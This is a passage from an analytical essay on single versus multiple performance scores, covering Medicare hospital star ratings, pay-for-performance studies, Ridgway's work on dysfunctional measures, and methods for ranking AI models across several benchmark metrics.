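A quarter of hospitals will always be in the lowest quarter for safety, however safe they all become, so a hospital can reduce its infections and still fall into that quarter if others reduce theirs by more. A member of the Yale team that develops the rating for Medicare acknowledged in the Hospital IQR Program's briefing that the rule could lower a hospital's rating even when its overall performance had improved. The team defends the rule by arguing that every hospital should be getting safer, and that no safety measure is close to the point where most hospitals have little left to improve.

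That defence is reasonable if the aim is to keep pressure on hospitals. A fixed standard would be more useful to a patient who wants to know whether a hospital has become safer, or to a manager who wants credit for making it safer.

Clustering has the same effect on hospitals with no safety problem. A simplified example has two bands and four hospitals, whose summary scores are 0, 1, 4 and 6. The best division puts 0 and 1 in the lower band and 4 and 6 in the upper one. The next year, the third hospital improves from 4 to 5 and the fourth from 6 to 12. The best division now puts 0, 1 and 5 in the lower band and 12 in the upper one, so the third hospital drops a band even though it improved and no hospital got worse.

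Many hospitals' ratings change from year to year. Of the 2,853 hospitals with stars in both 2025 and 2026, 1,526 kept the same rating, 814 gained at least one star and 513 lost at least one, according to the Hospital IQR Program. Two hospitals went from one star to four, and two went from five stars to two.

Some of this movement reflects changes in the measures rather than in the care. For 2026, Medicare added a hospital-wide mortality measure and five measures from surveys of outpatient surgery patients. It also retired one measure of maternity care and one of staff COVID-19 vaccination. The new mortality measure alone moved 315 hospitals to a higher peer group, where Medicare compared them with different hospitals.

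These changes make a rising rating hard to interpret. Kime (2026), in *VA hospitals earn top marks in federal review*, reports that the share of rated Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals with four or five stars was 67 percent in 2023, 58 percent in 2024 and 78 percent in 2026. Among all rated hospitals, the share was 42 percent. The department's secretary presented the latest ratings as evidence of better care for veterans, which may be right. But the rise could also come partly from new measures that suit VA hospitals, or from weaker results elsewhere. Distinguishing these explanations would require tracking the underlying measures over time on a fixed scale.

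### The earlier model and Adelman's alternative

Before 2021, an improving hospital could also lose stars because new data could change the weights of the measures. Medicare combined the measures within each group using a latent variable model instead of a plain average. The model treated the measures in a group as signs of a single underlying quality that nobody can observe directly. It estimated from the data how strongly each measure reflected that quality, and gave more weight to the measures that seemed to reflect it best.

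In *An Efficient Frontier Approach to Scoring and Ranking Hospital Performance* (2020), Daniel Adelman criticised this model because a hospital's score could fall when its measures improved. This can happen when the weights change from year to year. Suppose a hospital scores 2 on one safety measure and −1 on another, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, giving a safety score of 1.4. The next year it improves to 2.1 and −0.9, but the weights change to 0.3 and 0.7. Its safety score falls to zero even though it did better on both measures.

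A score with fixed positive weights rises whenever one measure improves and the others stay the same. Besides making the rating easier to explain, Medicare's switch to plain averages within each group therefore removed one way in which hospitals could lose credit for improving, although hospitals were still compared with one another.

Adelman proposed scoring hospitals against an efficient frontier, the boundary formed by the best combinations of results. This brings the rating closer to the idea of Pareto-optimality and gives managers a target that other hospitals' results suggest is within reach.

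A frontier score is still one number, so raising it doesn't guarantee that every metric improves. It is also relative. When the best hospitals improve, the frontier moves and all the others fall further behind it.

### How providers respond to rewards

The ratings show which trade-offs Medicare's formula rewards, but they don't establish that hospitals actually neglect some patients to gain stars. A hospital's measures can move in opposite directions for many reasons. Better evidence comes from programmes that paid only some providers for performance.

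The US health insurer PacifiCare ran one such programme, which introduced bonuses for groups of doctors in California. The main study of it, *Can You Get What You Pay For?* (Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal, 2010), compared the change in quality there with the change at groups in the Pacific Northwest that worked with the same insurer but were not eligible for the bonuses. It looked at both rewarded and unrewarded care and found no evidence of a major improvement in quality or a notable disruption. Kabra and colleagues cite the programme as one where unrewarded metrics deteriorated after the insurer began to pay for others. Their source is a book about incentives, and the main study does not support the claim.

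In an earlier evaluation, *Early Experience With Pay-for-Performance* (2005), Rosenthal, Frank and colleagues found small gains when they compared the same two regions on three rewarded measures. The rate of cervical cancer screening rose by 5.3 percentage points in California and by 1.7 in the Pacific Northwest. For breast cancer screening and blood-sugar tests for diabetics, the differences between the regions were not statistically significant.

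The PacifiCare results don't show that neglect is rare, either, because bonuses that barely changed the rewarded work had little chance of drawing effort away from the rest. The case for the improvement objective does not depend on this example. But to decide how much complexity to accept for the protection that objective offers, an agency needs to know how often providers neglect unrewarded work, and the PacifiCare results are poor evidence that they often do.

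The English hospital bonuses discussed earlier are more informative, because they seem to have harmed some patients outside the scheme while helping others. Atul Gupta's *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2021) estimated the effect of a Medicare programme that cuts payments to hospitals with high readmission rates, by comparing hospitals under more and less pressure from the penalty. Readmissions and mortality both fell in response, so the pressure on one metric seems to have improved another. But hospitals achieved part of the drop in readmissions by becoming less likely to admit patients who came back.

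Readmission counts for 22 percent of the star rating. A hospital gets the same credit whether fewer of its patients fall ill again or its doctors send more of the returning patients home. Mortality counts for the same share, so the rating would reflect some of the harm if patients died because they were sent home, but a patient who recovered more slowly at home might not affect any of the 52 measures.

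## What is lost when one score is replaced by several?

Publishing Medicare's five group scores instead of stars would reveal when a hospital's safety had dropped, but patients often couldn't tell which hospital was best. If a patient can reach ten hospitals and the five scores vary independently, then for about eight of the ten, on average, no other hospital in reach scores higher on all five. With only two scores, this is true of about three. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, which reduces these numbers. Still, someone with pneumonia can go to only one hospital, and a single score always ranks one first unless there is a tie.

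### The case for a single objective

Managers have the same problem when they set a budget. A manager choosing between hiring nurses and paying for antibiotic reviews may already know that nurses would do more to improve survival and reviews would do more to limit antibiotic use. Publishing the two metrics side by side does not help the manager choose.

The economist Michael Jensen argues in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001) that it is logically impossible to maximise in more than one dimension, so purposeful behaviour requires a single-valued objective. For companies, he defends total market value as that objective. Economic theory implies that maximising it also maximises social welfare if there are no monopolies and no externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on outsiders. The main rival is stakeholder theory, under which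 managers should serve everyone with a stake in the firm, such as employees and customers.

A hospital manager needs a way to choose as much as a company manager does, but no market sets a price on survival relative to restraint. The agency would have to decide for itself how much restraint a point of survival is worth.

Several scores also let a hospital end up worse off through a series of changes that each look defensible. Suppose a hospital at (65, 60), with survival listed first, moves to (90, 50), gaining 25 points of survival and losing 10 of restraint. The next year it moves to (60, 60), regaining the 10 points of restraint and losing 30 of survival. Managers can defend each change by pointing to the metric that rose, but over the two years the hospital has lost 5 points of survival and gained nothing. With two published metrics, only readers who compare the third year with the first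 will notice the loss. This cannot happen to a hospital that never lets a positively weighted sum of the two metrics fall, because (60, 60) has a lower sum than (65, 60) whatever the weights.

Jensen's logical claim is too strong, though. A hospital can maximise two metrics at once if one profile has the highest value of both. A manager can also act purposefully by putting survival first and comparing the use of restraint only when survival is tied. On a continuous scale, no single number can represent that ranking. A purposeful manager needs a rule for choosing, and a single number is the simplest one. An agency that publishes several scores has not supplied such a rule.

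### Ridgway's comparison

V. F. Ridgway had raised the same difficulty in 1956, in a paper that also criticised single and composite measures. Martin's summary of that paper, *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements*, recounts several of its cases. A public employment service judged its interviewers by how many interviews they held, so they rushed the interviews and placed very few applicants in jobs. Investigators with a quota of eight cases a month chose quick cases at the end of the month and left more urgent, difficult ones waiting.

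Using several measures avoids the narrow focus of a single score, but each employee then has to decide whether a gain on one measure is worth a loss on another. Carattino's *Quantifying performance using multiple measurements* quotes Ridgway's remark that the individual is "forced to rely upon his judgment". Employees under pressure to improve on one measure can also relieve that pressure by easing off on another. A composite measure makes this less tempting, because the lost effort lowers the total.

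A composite measure used by the US Air Force led to antagonism between crews, lower morale and distorted communication, according to Martin. Ridgway also mentions a composite that the American Institute of Management used to rank companies' managements, and reports no trouble with it, but that ranking came from outside the companies. The cases come from different organisations, so comparing them cannot establish which kind of measure does the least harm. *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, a later note on the paper, adds that by 1940 researchers in the Soviet Union had concluded that no single measure was enough to judge how well a firm was doing.

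*Measuring general managers' performances*, a later work on managers' pay, compares market measures, accounting measures and combinations of measures. It finds that each fails at least one reasonable criterion, although some suit particular situations better than others.

### Who should make the trade-off?

An agency that publishes one number makes the judgement that Ridgway's employees had to make, and it makes it for everyone when it sets the weights. If it averages survival and restraint, it treats one more death per hundred patients as no worse than one more patient per hundred receiving unnecessary antibiotics. Few patients would agree, and those who see only a score of 70.5 cannot tell that anyone made such a judgement.

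Several scores let readers see which choices depend on their own judgement. Among the five hospitals in the first example, patients can rule out D and E whatever they value, because other hospitals dominate them. If a patient uses a weighted sum, the choice between A (90, 50), B (88, 60) and C (86, 70) depends on whether a point of survival is worth more to them than five points of restraint. Patients who think it is worth more should choose A, and those who think it is worth less should choose C. An agency that publishes only the average ranks C first, which assumes that every patient values a point of survival less than five points of restraint.

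The question is harder with five scores. The patient may still have eight hospitals to consider, and would need to set four exchange rates between the scores. Many people would reasonably prefer to leave that to an expert panel, provided they could find out what the panel decided.

Sometimes the people who set the weights cannot agree on them. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes a committee whose members have incompatible goals. Education is a typical example, since the goals may include academic achievement, fitness for the job market, life satisfaction and informed citizenship. There may be no metric that correlates positively with all of their goals, and a compromise that ignores the conflict can be worse than no metric at all.

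The extreme case should be rare. If the goals are measurable quantities, some weighted sum with no negative weights correlates positively with each of them, unless a weighted total of the goals never varies, which is the fixed-total condition again. But a positive correlation is a weak guarantee. Even if a score correlates with survival across hospitals, a hospital may still be able to raise its score by letting survival fall.

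Manheim lists simplicity as one virtue of a metric, because complex metrics may motivate people less and cost more to use. He does not conclude that organisations should publish everything, and he recommends structured discussion to reach a compromise on the goals themselves.

In *Why Measure Performance*, Behn gives a different reason to publish more than one number. Public managers use measures to evaluate, control, budget, motivate, promote, celebrate, learn and improve, and no single measure suits all eight purposes. This supports having different scores for different uses, but each reader could still be given only one. A patient could use a single number to choose a hospital while the hospital's managers work from a full list.

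### Readers may recombine the scores

Publishing several scores achieves less if readers then combine them into one, and the organisations that publish AI benchmarks usually do this themselves. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, report that the usual practice is to rank models by their average score across tasks. Another common method uses the mean win rate, the share of rival models that a model beats, averaged over the tasks or metrics.

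Google Cloud gives engineers similar advice in *Scoring approaches*, a guide for users of AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs. AlphaEvolve can track the best trade-offs among several metrics, but the guide suggests starting with one objective because it is much simpler to reason about and debug.

Scores can also affect behaviour when the publisher attaches no reward to them. Ridgway argues in *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* that people tend to read measures introduced purely for information as defining the important parts of a job. Hospital staff may therefore treat a table of scores as a list of targets.

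Patients may be less systematic than the publishers, engineers and employees in these examples. Some may look at only one score, which amounts to giving it all the weight. If each patient uses some weighted sum of the scores and a hospital wants to appeal to all patients, the hospital in effect faces a single score with the patients' average weights. If half the patients look only at survival and the other half weigh survival and restraint equally, the average weights are 0.75 on survival and 0.25 on restraint.

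With these weights, the hospital in the opening example would lose appeal by giving up 4 points of survival for 5 of restraint, even though that trade would raise its plain average. One advantage of publishing both metrics is that patients' values shape the incentive. But the hospital would still gain appeal by giving up 2 points of restraint for 1 of survival, so the improvement objective does not stop readers from rewarding a hospital when one of its scores falls.

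### Ranking AI models by several metrics

An organisation might hope to rank every pair of models without choosing weights, by placing one model above another if it does better on more of the metrics. Gordienko and colleagues tested this rule on MMLU, the collection of exam questions mentioned earlier, using published results for 23 language models of the GPT-4 generation on 57 subjects. The results for three models on Formal Logic were as follows.

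| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model therefore beats the next on two of the three metrics, in a cycle, so no ranking of the models agrees with all three comparisons.

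Averaging each model's rank across the metrics avoids cycles, but adding a model can change the order of two others. On High School World History, Claude 3 Opus ranked third among the 15 most accurate models, ahead of GPT-3.5. When the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, just behind GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's rank on time but not GPT-3.5's. Adding one model caused at least one such flip in 44 of the 57 subjects.

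Both problems arise from using only the order of the models on each metric. In Formal Logic, GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by being 0.08 seconds faster and 0.17 bytes shorter, despite being 25 percentage points less accurate. A fixed-weight sum of the original values would account for the size of each difference and produce neither cycles nor flips. Gordienko and colleagues avoid averages because these require a meaningful scale, which a criterion such as interpretability may lack. Medicare's standardised scores also account for the size of each difference, but adding hospitals changes the standard deviations and therefore the effective weights. This can reverse the order of two incomparable hospitals, but never of two where one dominates the other.

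### When the votes give a coherent ranking

Arrow's theorem, a famous result about voting, shows that with at least three options no method can turn every possible combination of rankings into one coherent ranking while meeting a few reasonable requirements. One of these is that the order of two options should depend only on how the voters rank those two. Gordienko and colleagues look for combinations of rankings on which majority voting meets all the requirements. They study three conditions:

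- The metrics are single-peaked if the models fit on a line such that each metric has one best model, and models rank lower on that metric the further they are from it on either side.
- The metrics are group-separable if any set of three or more models splits into two groups, with every metric ranking one group entirely above the other. The metrics may disagree about which group is better.
- The metrics are distance-restricted to degree 1 if any two of them disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

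Each condition guarantees a coherent majority ranking, although single-peakedness and group separability do so only when the number of metrics is odd. None of the conditions is necessary. The table shows, for sets of three metrics, how often the rankings met two of the conditions and how often the majority ranking was coherent.

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Coherent ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
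| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100.00% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The high figures are less reassuring than they look because the accuracy metrics are nearly copies of one another. They differ mainly in how much extra text or odd formatting they allow in an answer. When two of the three votes come from accuracy metrics that almost always agree, they outvote efficiency and the result is a ranking by accuracy. An organisation that includes two versions of accuracy has therefore given accuracy more weight without saying so. Dominance does not have this problem, since adding an exact copy of a metric never changes which profiles dominate which.

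Of all the combinations of models, metrics and subjects tested, 93.65 percent gave a coherent ranking. The researchers also found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. These results are compatible because the search counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle on any three of six metrics. Cycles are therefore easy to find, even though most combinations contain none.

If none of the conditions holds, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether the majority ranking is coherent, and then whether one model beats all the others. If neither holds, they shortlist the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it. They tested this procedure on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks, with seven classifiers ranked by accuracy, training time and prediction time. Only four datasets met a sufficient condition, but 40 gave a coherent ranking.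 Another 21 had an overall winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set.

A shortlist can include a dominated model. If three metrics rank four models as P Q R S, Q R S P and R S P Q, from best to worst, then on most of the metrics P beats Q, Q beats R, R beats S and S beats P. All four make the shortlist, although S is worse than R on every metric. Choosing the most accurate model on the shortlist, as the researchers suggest when accuracy matters most, would avoid S. Removing dominated models before counting any votes would be simpler.

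### A coherent ranking does not protect every metric

A coherent ranking can still fail the improvement objective of Kabra and colleagues. On the subject Human Aging, the votes are single-peaked and rank GPT-4-0613 first, GPT-3.5 second and GPT-4-1106-Preview last, although GPT-4-1106-Preview is the most accurate of the three. A developer who replaced it with either of the others would move up the ranking but lose accuracy, which violates the improvement objective.

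Dominance cannot produce cycles, because if f dominates g and g dominates h, then f dominates h. Nor can a third profile change how two profiles compare. But dominance leaves many pairs unordered. Majority voting orders those pairs too, but it can do so coherently only when the metrics' rankings have the right structure.

A single number can meet the improvement objective only if no two attainable profiles are incomparable, so all the metrics must rank the profiles in the same order, ties aside. Even distance restriction to degree 1 is too loose, because it allows two metrics to disagree on one pair, and that pair is then incomparable. The objective also covers more options than a benchmark, which ranks only existing models, because a score that guides improvement has to work for every profile a rated party could reach.

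### Floors, tables and priorities

An agency can try to keep the clarity of one number while limiting its dangers. Suppose a hospital scores (88, 60) on two metrics and can move to (89, 63), (85, 75), (80, 84) or (91, 40). Only the move to (89, 63) improves both metrics. The table shows which profile the hospital would choose to get the highest rank or headline score.

| What the agency publishes | Hospital's choice | Survival | Restraint |
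|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | (80, 84) | −8 | +24 |
| Average, with floors of 85 and 50 | (85, 75) | −3 | +15 |
| Average as the headline, beside both metrics | (80, 84) | −8 | +24 |
| Rank by survival, with restraint to break ties | (91, 40) | +3 | −20 |

None of these leads the hospital to (89, 63).

With floors, the agency ranks any hospital that misses a floor below every hospital that meets them all. Medicare's safety cap is a mild version that applies to one group of measures. Floors preserve the optimality objective, because any profile that dominated the hospital's choice would also meet the floors and have a higher average. They also limit the possible loss on each metric to the gap between its current value and its floor. Here survival can fall by 3 points, but at a hospital with 95 percent survival it could fall by 10, so a uniform floor protects patients at the best hospitals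 least. A hospital too far below a floor to reach it may also see no point in improving.

Publishing the average beside the full table is useful because it exposes the 8-point fall in survival, but it does not change the hospital's choice if money or prestige depends on the average. With the mixture of patients described earlier, the hospital would gain nothing by moving to (80, 84), because its appeal would stay at 81. Whether the hospital gains therefore depends on how many patients consider the separate scores. Google Cloud similarly recommends giving AlphaEvolve's language model the separate scores along with the main objective so that it can reason about trade-offs.

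A single score can preserve a priority order if the top metric moves in fixed steps. For a program that plays a game, Google Cloud suggests scoring matches won plus w times the share of possible points, with w below 1. An extra win then raises the score more than any gain in points could. If an agency records survival in whole percentage points, it can add restraint with a weight of 0.009, so that 100 points of restraint add less to the score than one point of survival. The drawback is that the smallest gain in the top metric outweighs any loss in the others, such as the 20-point fall in restraint.

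Rounding can weaken the priority given to survival. If the agency rounds survival to the nearest 5 points before comparing hospitals, then 88, 89 and 91 all count as 90, and the agency ranks them by restraint. The hospital now chooses (89, 63). But a hospital at 92 could let survival fall to 88 to gain a point of restraint. A hospital with 87 percent survival and perfect restraint would also rank below one with 88 percent survival and no restraint.

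The agency could instead set each hospital's floors at its own current values. Only (88, 60) and (89, 63) would then meet the floors, and (89, 63) would have the higher average. But these floors have the same weaknesses as a score based on yearly gains. Noise would put almost every hospital below at least one of its 52 floors, and managers could benefit from a bad year because it would lower the next year's floors.
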